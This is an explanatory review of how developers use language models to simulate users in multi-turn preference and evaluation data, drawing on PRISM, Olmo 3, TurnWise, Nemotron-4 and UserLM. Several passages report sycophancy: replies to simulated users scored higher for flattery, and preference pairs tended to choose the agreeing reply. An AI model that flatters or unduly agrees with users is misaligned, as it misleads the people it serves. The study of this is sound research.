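# Model-simulated users in preference and evaluation data

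## Simulated users, follow-up turns and preference data

A user simulator is a program that writes the user's side of a conversation with a chatbot or another dialogue system. According to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), researchers used simulated users before large language models (LLMs) to test recommender systems and systems that carry out tasks through dialogue. Simulators are now usually LLMs themselves, and developers use them both to test assistants and to write conversations for training them.

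Assistants do worse over several turns than single-question tests suggest, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites this gap as the reason realistic simulators have become a research focus. Most user messages in a long conversation are follow-up turns, meaning those after the first. If a language model writes these turns, the data may pick up its phrasing, the topics it tends towards and the cooperative manner it learned in training as an assistant. The question is whether this happens, and whether it changes trained assistants and test scores.

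### How developers make a multi-turn preference pair

Preference tuning is a late stage in training an assistant. The developer collects preference pairs, each consisting of a context (the conversation so far), two candidate replies, and a label that marks the better reply as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The developer then adjusts the model so that the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen reply need not be correct, only better than the rejected one, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both replies are wrong.

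At the first turn of a conversation, the context is only the user's first message, u1. At the second turn, it also includes the assistant's reply, a1, and the user's follow-up, u2. A preference pair at the second turn consists of this context and two candidates for the next reply, a2. Both candidates have to answer u2, but nobody labels u2 itself.

According to Lambert, labellers usually compare replies only at the final prompt, so a five-turn conversation may yield a single pair. In other projects, they compare replies at every turn, and the conversation normally continues from the chosen reply. PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, used a similar method (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Each participant typed an opening message and rated up to four replies, each from a different model. The highest-scoring model stayed for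 the rest of the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two new replies from it. These later replies were more alike than the first ones, and their scores were closer together.

During training, developers mask the earlier turns from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so the model learns to answer u2 but isn't directly trained to imitate it. A strange u2 can affect the model only through the replies and the label.

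The labeller can be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares replies in a person's place. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's label under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias, so their errors consistently lean the same way. This rule is about labels, and the more important question here is whether it also holds for the user's messages.

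### Opening, following up and judging

A model can take the user's place in writing the opening request, writing the follow-ups, or judging the replies. If a developer uses one model for all three tasks, it will be hard to tell which task caused a distortion.

One experiment came close to separating them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, who talked with four assistants and ranked them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then played each participant, based on that person's profile. In one condition, it only read the four human transcripts and ranked the assistants. In another, it wrote the opening messages and follow-up turns itself, then ranked the assistants. In a further condition, it was given the participant's real opening message and did the rest.

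When GPT-4o only judged the conversations, it picked the participant's favourite assistant in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. When it also simulated the user throughout, the figure fell to 32.3%. The participants were not perfectly consistent either, as their own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Starting the simulation from the participant's real opening message gave results comparable to full simulation, which suggests that the opening request is not the main cause of the lower accuracy. However, the comparison is not clean, because a simulator that holds its own conversations ranks different text from the text the person ranked.

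A simulated user that writes follow-up turns also has to decide when to end the conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) define a simulator's work as starting a conversation, following up and ending it, and do not include judging the assistant. Other developers have the simulator do both. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes training set-ups in which an external LLM judge supplies the reward, then proposes a simulator that itself evaluates the assistant after each turn.

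Developers also build simulators in different ways. A role-play simulator is an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which includes a summary of the user's goal and the chat history. The model must stay in character, avoid copying the summary, and return a fixed signal once it has reached the goal or the assistant can help no further. A trained user simulator, such as UserLM-8b from Naous and colleagues, is a model fine-tuned on turns that real users wrote. In self-talk, one model writes both the user's and the assistant's turns.

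### A constructed example

In an invented example, a user asks for a cover letter for a job as a warehouse night-shift supervisor. The assistant writes five paragraphs, one of which says that the applicant has led a team of twenty. A person might reply, "too long. and it was 6 people not 20". A role-play simulator might write, "Thank you, this is a wonderful start! Could you please shorten the letter to about 250 words and correct the team size to six? I would also appreciate some advice on how to present my leadership skills to potential employers."

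The most visible difference is in the wording. The human message has nine words, no capitals and no named subject, while the simulated one reads like a business email. The topic also differs, since the person wants the letter fixed and the simulated user wants advice about presenting oneself. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in topic in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, which matched 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. In the job-application conversations, GPT-4o-mini simulating the user tended to ask for guidance, such as how to improve a résumé, while real users mostly asked the assistant to write or change something.

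Simulated users are also more cooperative than real ones. When a response is too long, a simulated user might thank the assistant and ask for a specific word count, whereas a real person might just complain and leave the assistant to work out how much to cut.

When a labeller compares two candidate replies to the terse message, a good reply has to guess a sensible length and correct the number without fuss, and one that asks for a word count may well lose. The polite message leaves nothing to guess, so the labeller compares the replies on the quality of their career advice and can't show a preference for assistants that cope with vague complaints.

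The contrast is exaggerated, and simulators err in both directions. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, GPT-4o-mini with a generic persona wrote 418, and UserLM-8b wrote 90.

### Why developers simulate users

The obvious reason to simulate users is to save money. The PRISM-X participants earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, which comes to roughly £5,500 for 530 people, excluding recruitment and software. That is affordable once, but less so for every new version of a model. *SimulatorArena* (2025) recommends simulators as a low-cost substitute for people in multi-turn tests.

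Time may matter more, since a simulator is available whenever the assistant is. Lambert describes contracts under which a data vendor delivers human preferences in weekly batches over about six weeks, with the buyer's models running throughout. Multi-turn data is particularly awkward to collect because the conversation has to continue in real time. Lambert considers this impractical if the person who writes the prompts cannot also label the replies. Liu and colleagues also cite reproducibility, because a human study is hard to repeat under the same conditions.

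A developer could avoid using either people or simulators by writing the follow-ups in advance, as in the benchmark MT-Bench. But someone who writes a follow-up before seeing the reply cannot object to a mistake in it, and *SimulatorArena* criticises the resulting conversations as unnatural and shallow.

Simulation also gives developers control over the task. Naous and colleagues condition their simulator on a short statement of intent, so a developer can steer it towards a coding problem, for example. *MUSIC* (2025) uses models on both sides of the conversation to produce training data for a reward model (a model that scores replies during training). The conversations come in pairs, one deliberately worse than the other, which ordinary traffic does not provide. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that using synthetic multi-turn conversations in preference tuning improved multi-turn results by up to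 9.2 points, with gains even when they made up less than 5% of the preference data. These gains do not show how the same number of real conversations would have performed.

Privacy is the last reason, and it explains why real follow-ups are scarce. People tell chatbots their names, their employers and their illnesses. Companies hold enormous logs, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) observe in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that companies often withhold them for competitive reasons and because the data is proprietary. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, repeats its analyses on a public corpus because the Copilot data cannot be released.

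### Where real follow-ups come from

Research on simulated users relies on three public corpora. The number of follow-ups in each corpus is roughly the number of user turns minus the number of conversations.

| Corpus | Described by | Collection period | Conversations | Follow-up turns | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Zhao and colleagues | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1.04 million | about 1.6 million | People using a free chatbot |
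| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Zheng and colleagues | April to August 2023 | 1 million | about 1 million | Visitors to a model-comparison site |
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | November to December 2023 | 8,011 | about 19,000 | Paid participants |

To build *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts, then removed names, phone numbers and similar details. Only about 41% of the conversations go beyond the first turn, so a simulator instructed to continue will not reproduce the majority that end there.

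LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors could try 25 models, alone or side by side. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) cautions that people use these sessions to probe and compare models, so a follow-up may be a test rather than a sign of what the user needs. In PRISM, follow-ups were prompted partly by the study, which required participants to send at least one and asked them to vary conversation length between two and ten turns. The study also instructed the models to stay within 50 words, so participants were reacting to much shorter replies than a chatbot normally gives.

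Only PRISM pairs real follow-up turns with ratings of the replies, and it is by far the smallest of these datasets. Developers who want a large amount of labelled multi-turn data have to collect or generate it.

All three corpora are also getting old. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found large spikes in traffic late in the period and kept only conversations from before September 2024. Users have changed in the meantime. Among the people who returned for PRISM-X, daily use of language models rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and daily users may well write differently from first-time users. The data used to train and evaluate simulators can also overlap. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on WildChat. Liu and colleagues took the 1,000 real conversations for their comparison from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, so they expected UserLM-8b to have an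 advantage.

### Three separate claims

The complaint that simulated users spoil the data contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The first is that simulated turns differ from real ones. This is the easiest to test, by giving people and simulators the same tasks and comparing what they write. Any such difference, in behaviour or in results, is called the sim-to-real gap. There is already a good deal of evidence for it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulators as too verbose and uniformly polite, and in PRISM-X an automatic grader gave human messages 7.28 out of 10 for naturalness and simulated ones 2.27.

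The difference between simulated and real users does not necessarily enter the data. A developer can filter the conversations, rewrite the odd turns or mix in real ones, and a preference pair contains replies and a label as well as user messages. Inspecting the finished pairs would show whether the difference remains. One result from PRISM-X suggests that it also affects the assistants' replies. On ten-point scales, replies to simulated users scored 0.41 higher for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) and 1.25 higher for opinionatedness than replies to people.

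The third claim, that the trained model or the score changes, is the hardest to establish. For training, the cleanest test would be to tune two copies of one model on data that differs only in who wrote the follow-ups, then have real people use both. For scores, the same assistants have to be tested with both real and simulated users. The third claim does not follow from the first. In *PRISM-X*, by Kirk and colleagues, simulated users differed from people on all six measured traits of conversational style, yet they ranked the four assistants in the same overall order, with a correlation of 0.98 between the estimated strengths. However, four assistants is a small sample, and simulated users could rank assistants correctly while scoring all of them too high.

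## How models write follow-up turns for preference data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its language models with their training data, so outsiders can trace a simulated follow-up turn from the method that produced it to the finished preference pair. Ai2 preference-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of its Olmo 3 model family, on 259,922 prompts (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). For 10,000 of them, just under 4%, a language model wrote part of the user's side of a multi-turn conversation.

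### Self-talk and synthetic context in Olmo 3

Ai2 used two methods, each for 5,000 conversations. Both build each conversation from a single prompt in the preference data of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model family. The first, self-talk, continues the conversation from that prompt. In the second, which Ai2 calls synthetic context, a model writes other questions on the same subject or paraphrases of the prompt. Ai2 adds an answer to each and places these exchanges before the original prompt as earlier turns in the conversation.

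In the cover letter example, the invented request opens the conversation under self-talk, and the text of the letter is available to the model that writes the user's next message. A conversation written with synthetic context might instead open with "How do I describe shift work on a résumé?" and end with the request for a cover letter.

The candidate replies always answer the last user message. In self-talk, a model wrote that message, while in synthetic context it is the original prompt, and the model wrote only the history before it. If a person wrote the prompt, an odd simulated turn in synthetic context can affect the pair only through the history, so self-talk is more worrying. But a synthetic-context turn is hardly a follow-up, because the model has no reply to react to. MT-Bench's prewritten follow-ups have the same weakness.

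The two candidate replies come from a strong model and a weak one, either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the 32-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model. The stronger model's reply counts as chosen, without a person or an LLM judge comparing the two. This method, called the delta-learning heuristic, relies more on the gap between the replies than on the quality of the better one. When tested on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, further training to imitate Qwen3 32B's replies lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while preference tuning on those replies, paired with Qwen3 0.6B's, raised it to 72.9.

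With no judge involved, a judge's taste can't distort these 10,000 labels. However, the labels also don't depend on what the user wanted. If the strong model responds to a vague complaint by asking for a word count, and the weak one just shortens the letter, the pair rewards asking. Such data doesn't necessarily reward agreeing with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when only one reply in an Olmo 3 pair agreed with the user, it was the chosen one 34% of the time.

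Ettinger and colleagues made the two conversations in a pair differ only in the last reply, because conversations that differ at several turns are hard to rank. One may have the better second reply and the other the better third. Changing only the last reply also keeps the simulated user's messages identical in both conversations, so a polite user message can't indicate which reply was chosen.

Ai2 then kept only the multi-turn pairs whose chosen and rejected replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Larger models write longer replies, and in a fifth of the unfiltered delta-learning pairs the chosen reply was at least 564 tokens longer. Without the limit, a model could learn to prefer longer replies. The filter applies only to the replies, so it doesn't remove conversations in which the simulated user writes three paragraphs where a person would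 write nine words.

Real users supply much of the rest. Of the prompts for preference tuning, 30,248 come from WildChat. The developers decided early to cap its share at 35% of the mix, and a footnote suggests that anyone who read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

Most of the simulated follow-ups in Olmo 3 Instruct's training come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Ai2's examples for this stage include 200,000 synthetic conversations about using software tools. OpenAI models wrote all the user requests, tool outputs and assistant messages in them. Some 42% of these conversations, or about 85,000, have more than one user turn, which is more than eight times the number in the preference data. Anyone who found a habit in Olmo 3 Instruct that seemed to come from simulated users would have to rule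 out supervised fine-tuning as the source before attributing it to preference tuning.

### Stacking model-written turns before a real prompt

*TurnWise*, four of whose five authors also worked on Olmo 3, tested both kinds of multi-turn data on Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. For its version of synthetic context, the paper drew prompts at random from the WildChat portion of Olmo 3's supervised data and discarded any shorter than 15 characters. GPT-4.1 then wrote several possible user messages from each prompt, independently of one another. Some paraphrase the prompt, to represent a user who dislikes the first answer and tries again, and others ask about something related, to represent a user who is exploring. The paper combined these messages, each with a reply, into conversations of two to eight user turns and put the original WildChat prompt last.

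Stacking takes less computation because GPT-4.1 never has to process a growing transcript. It also keeps the conversation from drifting off its subject, and keeping the original prompt at the end preserves any preference pair that already exists for it. But the conversations are less realistic, because the supposedly dissatisfied user only rephrases the request, while many people would first say what was wrong with the answer.

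For self-talk, the researchers scripted three user behaviours: amending an earlier instruction, asking for clarification of a reply, and building on new information from the assistant. They based the scripts on more than 200 real conversations from Ai2's own chat site and checked their impressions against WildChat and LMSYS conversations. Users mostly seemed either to work towards one output over several turns or to explore a subject. A model still chooses the simulated user's words, and the scripts don't cover users who abruptly change the subject or give up.

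WildChat also contains real follow-ups, but when a prompt came from a multi-turn conversation, *TurnWise* kept only the first user message. Later messages are difficult to keep because each one responds to a particular reply. In Olmo 3's supervised data, Ai2 replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from GPT-4.1. After such a replacement, a follow-up like "it was 6 people not 20" may refer to an error that is no longer there.

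Developers could keep the old reply as context. When *TurnWise* put GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies into its test conversations, scores changed by at most two points and the models' ranking stayed the same. This suggests that weak earlier replies do little harm, at least in testing. Using the real follow-ups therefore looks feasible, and it would have let *TurnWise* make the most important comparison here, between real and model-written follow-ups.

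### What the added conversations did to test scores

The self-comparison score in *TurnWise* measures whether a model gets worse in conversation. The model answers the same instruction twice, once at the end of a multi-turn conversation and once on its own, and GPT-4.1 picks the better reply. The score is the percentage of the time that the multi-turn reply wins, so a score below 50 means the model does worse in conversation. A second score compares the multi-turn reply with GPT-4's answer to the instruction alone, adjusting for length.

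| Conversations added to Olmo 3's preference data | Self-comparison | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| 10,000 stacked | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 40.9 | 38.7 |
| The same 10,000, cut to one user turn | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| 20,000 stacked and self-talk | 44.2 | 43.4 |

The gap between 41.2 and 40.9 is too small to interpret because each figure comes from a single run. With supervised fine-tuning, stacked conversations alone also did slightly better than the mixture, 42.9 against 41.9, and the researchers conclude that stacking produces stronger data than self-talk. They did not train on self-talk alone, so they inferred this by comparing the mixture with stacked conversations alone.

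The conversations with one user turn contain no follow-ups, yet they account for 3.9 of the 5.9 points that the full mixture of 10,000 gained on self-comparison. Against GPT-4, the later turns added only 0.1. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the model more chat data with a strong contrast between replies. Longer conversations were not consistently better. Cutting the data to two turns gave 41.6 on self-comparison and cutting it to four gave 42.9, both above the full-length result. Still, the one-turn data can't explain the whole gain, as the researchers point out, and doubling the data helped on both measures.

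Another problem is that the test resembles the training data. Each test conversation ends with an instruction from AlpacaEval, an existing single-turn benchmark, and a model wrote the related questions that come before it. Each question makes sense by itself, as in a stacked training conversation, so a model can do well by answering the last message in full and treating the earlier messages as background. Replying to a message like "Too long" would take a different skill, because the model would have to use the earlier turns.

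In *TurnWise*, GPT-4.1 wrote the stacked user turns, wrote the chosen reply in some of the training pairs, and judged the results. It also screened the test conversations and flagged 64 faulty turns; the researchers then rewrote 22 and removed 39. Some of Olmo 3's gain may therefore reflect a closer match with GPT-4.1's preferences. The paper makes a good case that training on synthetic conversations helps Olmo 3, but its evidence comes from tests on synthetic conversations.

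### What developers give the simulated user

Self-talk was in use before Olmo 3. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) introduced UltraChat, a dataset of conversations between two chat models, one of them prompted to imitate a human user. It grew to over a million conversations, and later projects copied it. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024) made a Dutch counterpart by taking the opening messages of about 200,000 UltraChat conversations and having GPT-4 talk to itself in Dutch about each one.

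That project also assigned personas to the simulated user, in the hope that a model trained on varied users would respond well to varied people. One persona has a poor command of Dutch, one asks pointed questions in a dry style, and one likes to joke. Personas can make simulated users differ from each other, but having many of them doesn't show whether GPT-4's idea of a struggling language learner resembles a real one.

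NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) prints the prompts that produced its simulated user turns. Each one contains the conversation so far and asks for a follow-up "in the tone of User", with no extraneous words. The basic version asks for nothing else, a second asks for a complex question, and a third asks the model to be critical and to write something concise with "a real-life tone". NVIDIA writes that it found explicit prompts defining distinct user personalities essential for getting the behaviour it wanted, though the printed prompts describe the kind of question more than the user's personality.

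They also don't give the simulated user a goal. A real person who asks for a cover letter has a job in mind and knows how many people they supervised. A model with only the transcript has no such facts to check the letter against, so it has to invent its next request from what the assistant wrote. It can ask for more detail or a new angle, but it can't detect that the letter says twenty people when the real number was six.

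Other developers set a purpose for each conversation in advance. *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report* (2024) describes conversations that a model planned before they began. DBRX, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large then each wrote both sides of conversations, following the plans. To make preference data, the researchers revised the final turn according to written principles. A plan keeps a conversation coherent, but if one model has the plan and writes both sides, everything the simulated user wants is already in the assistant's input.

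This matters most when the user should know less than the assistant. In Olmo 3's tool conversations, one model writes the request, the tool's output and the answer, so nothing separates the user's knowledge from the assistant's. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses a stricter setup, training assistants by reinforcement learning against a fixed simulator that can't see the system instructions, the tool calls or their raw results. The simulated customer is therefore less likely to mention a database field that no customer could know about.

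Some projects deliberately simulate users who make mistakes. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which trains a tutor for African languages, includes learner messages with errors of language or understanding. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the good replies to these messages, and small Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models wrote the bad ones, much as in Olmo 3. The tutor therefore practises on mistakes, but they are the ones a developer thought to put into a template, and a learner may make others.

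### What filtering removes

NVIDIA deleted polite phrases such as "Thank you for ..." from the simulated user's turns to imitate real questions, an early acknowledgement that the unedited turns were too polite. The fix is superficial. Without the thanks, the cover-letter message in the first section would still be a well-organised request with an exact word count and a question about leadership.

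This editing applied to the supervised data, which consisted of three-turn dialogues. NVIDIA built its multi-turn preference data separately. It took opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. One of NVIDIA's own intermediate models then wrote both the assistant's answer and the user's second question, and several models wrote candidate replies to this model-written question. The report does not mention removing polite phrases at this stage.

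NVIDIA used a program to label pairs whose replies could be checked against a maths answer or a formatting rule. For the rest, it used an LLM judge in early rounds and a reward model later. On a set of comparisons between replies of similar quality, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%, which is close to chance. The reward model was trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples, so human judgement indirectly shaped the labels, but there was no similar human input to the simulated questions.

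NVIDIA also used the reward model to screen the supervised dialogues and removed those below a set score. This may tend to remove the conversations in which the simulated user was most demanding, because harder prompts seem to get lower-scoring answers. NVIDIA found that answers to its synthetic single-turn prompts scored higher for helpfulness than answers to real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and took this to mean that the real prompts were harder.

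The same problem can arise when developers filter for success. *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (2024) has language models play both user and assistant in task conversations, automatically scores how far each conversation succeeded, and uses the scores to select training data. Training on this data improved the assistants. But a conversation may fail because the assistant is poor or because the user is vague, impatient or mistaken, and a success score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Developers who want examples of an assistant coping with a difficult user would have to keep some of the failures, perhaps as rejected replies.

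NVIDIA's *Multi-Turn Chat*, a more recent recipe, makes the user's mood an explicit setting. It generates conversations about technical support, personal finances and education in which mood, length and complexity vary, and an LLM judge rates the user's messages for toxicity. A developer could use the rating to check that angry users sound angry, or to filter those users out.

### Pairs with human labels or human follow-ups

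People can still select the preference pairs when a model writes the user's turns. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a simulated customer with a set communication style makes a complaint and responds to a service agent. The researchers used separate prompts for the opening complaint and the later turns. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on high-scoring conversations, then had it write five replies at selected points. From these, they picked by hand 1,018 preference pairs that addressed weaknesses they had already identified.

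Hand-picking lets someone reject a pair in which the simulated customer makes no sense, while Olmo 3's automatic labeling does not. But it limits the size of the dataset, and a person choosing between replies to a simulated complaint still has to guess what the customer would have wanted. In PRISM, the participant who wrote the follow-up also scored the replies, and so knew what the follow-up meant.

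| Preference data | Opening user message | Last user message | Basis for choosing a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, self-talk | Prompt from Tülu 3 data | Language model | Strength of the model that wrote it |
| Olmo 3, synthetic context | Language model | Prompt from Tülu 3 data | Strength of the model that wrote it |
| *TurnWise*, stacked | GPT-4.1 | WildChat user | Strength of the model that wrote it |
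| NVIDIA, two-turn | ShareGPT user | NVIDIA's intermediate model | Program, LLM judge or reward model |
| *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* | Simulated customer | Simulated customer | Researchers' selection |
| PRISM | Participant | Same participant | Same participant's ratings |

PRISM's replies are very similar to each other after the first turn, which is a drawback for preference tuning. Olmo 3's developers found that preference tuning needs a large contrast between chosen and rejected replies. When they modernised an older pipeline with better models, the improvement from tuning disappeared, probably because even the rejected replies were good, and they had to add worse replies deliberately. PRISM's later replies may therefore teach a model little, even though the follow-ups come from real users.

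The two approaches are compatible, however. A developer could take a conversation from PRISM or WildChat up to and including a real follow-up, have a strong and a weak model answer it, and label the pair as Ai2 does. Repeating this with simulated follow-ups would produce a second dataset with similar contrast, but with follow-ups written by a model instead of a person. Olmo 3, *TurnWise* and Nemotron-4 each had most of what this comparison requires.

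The number of training examples that include a simulated turn also depends on how developers split conversations. Ai2 makes one preference pair from the end of each conversation. *EngGPT2* (2026) makes a separate training example for every assistant turn, with the full history before it. A conversation with five assistant turns yields five examples, and the user's second message appears in four of them. If a model wrote that message, the model's quirks appear in all four.

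### What Anthropic has published about Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explains how the company gave Claude 3 traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude played the user by writing messages a person might send, such as questions about values or about Claude itself. It then wrote several replies to each message in keeping with the desired traits, and ranked them by how well they fitted those traits. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings, and its researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

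A Big Technology article says instead that Anthropic asks people to write both the messages and the replies. Anthropic's own post deserves more weight because it states that this process uses only data that Claude generated. The article may also be describing another part of Claude's training.

The 2024 post describes single messages and replies and does not mention follow-up turns. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses this document, which sets out the values Claude should have, to construct conversations, responses and rankings for training future versions. Those conversations could well include simulated follow-ups. Neither post gives the prompts behind the user's messages, the number or length of the conversations, the filters, or the proportion of messages that came from real users, so an outsider can't tell whether Claude's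 preference data contains any simulated follow-ups, or how many.

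## How the wording and topics of simulated users differ from real ones

While building UserLM-8b, a model trained to simulate users, Naous and colleagues measured how far simulated users' messages differ from real ones. They compared real users' messages with those from assistants prompted to play a user and from models trained on the user's half of real conversations.

### Training a model on the user's turns

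Ordinary chat training teaches a model to write the assistant's turns. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model to write the user's turns. It reads the conversation up to and including an assistant reply and learns to write the user's next message. After the last reply, it learns to produce a special token that ends the conversation. A conversation with two user messages therefore gives three training examples: the opening, the follow-up and the ending.

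GPT-4o wrote the intents that steer the simulator. It read each conversation and stated its purpose in one sentence, without the details. In one of the hand-written examples GPT-4o had to follow, a request for five beautiful sights in Algeria becomes the goal of getting recommendations for places to see there. If the intent included every detail, the simulator could simply repeat GPT-4o's wording.

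The conversations came from the English part of WildChat. Many were near-copies of each other, and a single prompt template accounted for 81,196 of them. Removing the copies left 384,336 conversations. The researchers split these by user, so that no user's messages appeared in both the training and the test data. They trained two versions of UserLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about a million examples. Both started from Llama 3 base models, which can continue a text but have had no training as assistants.

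To see how closely each model fitted real user messages, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among seven equally likely tokens.

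On the user messages in PRISM, UserLM-8b scored 7.4 and UserLM-1b scored 10.3 when given the intent (lower is better). The chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 36.3. The 8B base model, which had no assistant training, did even worse at 40.9, so that training doesn't seem to explain the chat model's poor score. Much of the gap between the two Llama models and the UserLMs may exist because neither Llama model was trained to write the user's messages.

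In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both the base model and the chat version on the same million examples of real user messages. This did not undo the chat version's assistant training. Starting from the base model gave the 7.4, while starting from the chat version gave 27.3. The 1B models showed the same pattern, with 10.3 against 18.5.

The prompted models differed most from UserLM at the first turn, so averages over whole conversations overstate the difference in follow-ups.

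### Six tests of a simulated user

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real messages but gives little evidence about the messages the model writes itself, so Naous and colleagues ran six further tests.

| Test | Real users | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages (%) | 94.0 | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 |
| Words shared with the intent (%) | 1.7 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
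| Ending where the person ended (F1 score) | – | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Detector's average "human" score (%) | 90.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | – | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 |
| Keeping to the original request (%) | – | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 |

The simulated users played by GPT-4o share far more vocabulary with each other than real users do, even though they want different things. In a sample of 2,000 first messages from each source, about 94% of the words in a typical pair of real messages appeared in only one of the two, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Length may explain some of this difference, because long messages have more everyday words in common.

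Simulated users repeat wording from their instructions, as the overlap between their messages and the intent shows. For real users, the overlap was 1.7%. They never saw the intents, but a small overlap is expected because GPT-4o wrote each intent as a summary of the person's own conversation. When GPT-4o played the user, the overlap was more than four times as high, even though its prompt told it not to copy, and the chat version of Llama 3 8B reached 24%. If a developer has a model write the task descriptions, some of that model's words are likely to appear in the simulated user's turns.

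The F1 score for endings combines the share of the simulator's endings that were correct with the share of real endings it identified. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation.

The researchers tested whether a simulator stays in its role by having it ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant then said it was unsure and asked the simulator for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 61% of the time.

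The last test measures how often a simulated user follows the assistant to a new topic. For example, the user asks who sang a certain song, and the assistant doesn't know and offers to explore unusual musical instruments instead. GPT-4o accepted such offers in 29% of cases and UserLM-8b in 5%, so the assistant's suggestions can determine the topic when GPT-4o plays the user. There is no figure for people, but they surely accept some of these offers, so a simulator that always refuses isn't necessarily the most realistic.

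### Can a detector recognise a simulated user?

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave real user messages an average 90% likelihood of being human. Messages from assistants prompted to act as users scored 0 to 3%, although the prompts said that users make typos, skip punctuation and are lazy about typing. The trained simulators, which were the two UserLM models and USP-8b (fine-tuned by other researchers on LMSYS conversations), scored between 77% and 81%.

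The low scores are good evidence that prompting doesn't remove the assistant's style, but the high scores are weaker evidence of realism. Naous and colleagues point out that detectors focus on assistant text because most AI-written text comes from assistants. UserLM may pass partly because Pangram's training data included little text like it. In the comparison of 24 simulators described below, a simple classifier trained specifically to separate UserLM-8b's behaviour from that of real users was right 91% of the time on coding conversations. The classifier used descriptions of whole conversations instead of the raw text.

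The Pangram scores also cover only first messages of 50 to 200 tokens, because Pangram needs a reasonable amount of text. A follow-up like "too long. and it was 6 people not 20" is far too short to test, so the scores don't directly measure the turns that matter most in multi-turn preference data.

Language models can also detect simulated users. According to *Section 7* of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Claude models wrote fake user turns from summaries of conversations and then tried to tell real transcripts from fake ones. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above chance and Haiku 4.5 was at chance. Mythos Preview's fakes included natural typos and long file paths, but across models, spotting fakes improved faster than writing them.

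Each model judged its own simulated users, so the scores are hard to interpret. Haiku 4.5 may write convincing users, or it may be a poor judge.

### Why larger assistants were not better simulators

Naous and colleagues found no trend of more capable prompted assistants imitating people better. GPT-4o sounded slightly more like a user than GPT-4o-mini, with better results on variety, overlap with the intent and the detector score, but it was much worse at ending the conversation, staying in role and keeping to the request. (The paper's text reports two wins out of six for GPT-4o, but the figures show three.)

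The researchers suggest that assistants are trained to please whoever they are talking to, while a user has to be stubborn about what they want. More thorough assistant training would then make a model harder to turn into a user, which fits the finding that the 8B chat model was a worse starting point for fine-tuning than the 1B one. Size isn't the obstacle, since UserLM improved with size on all six tests.

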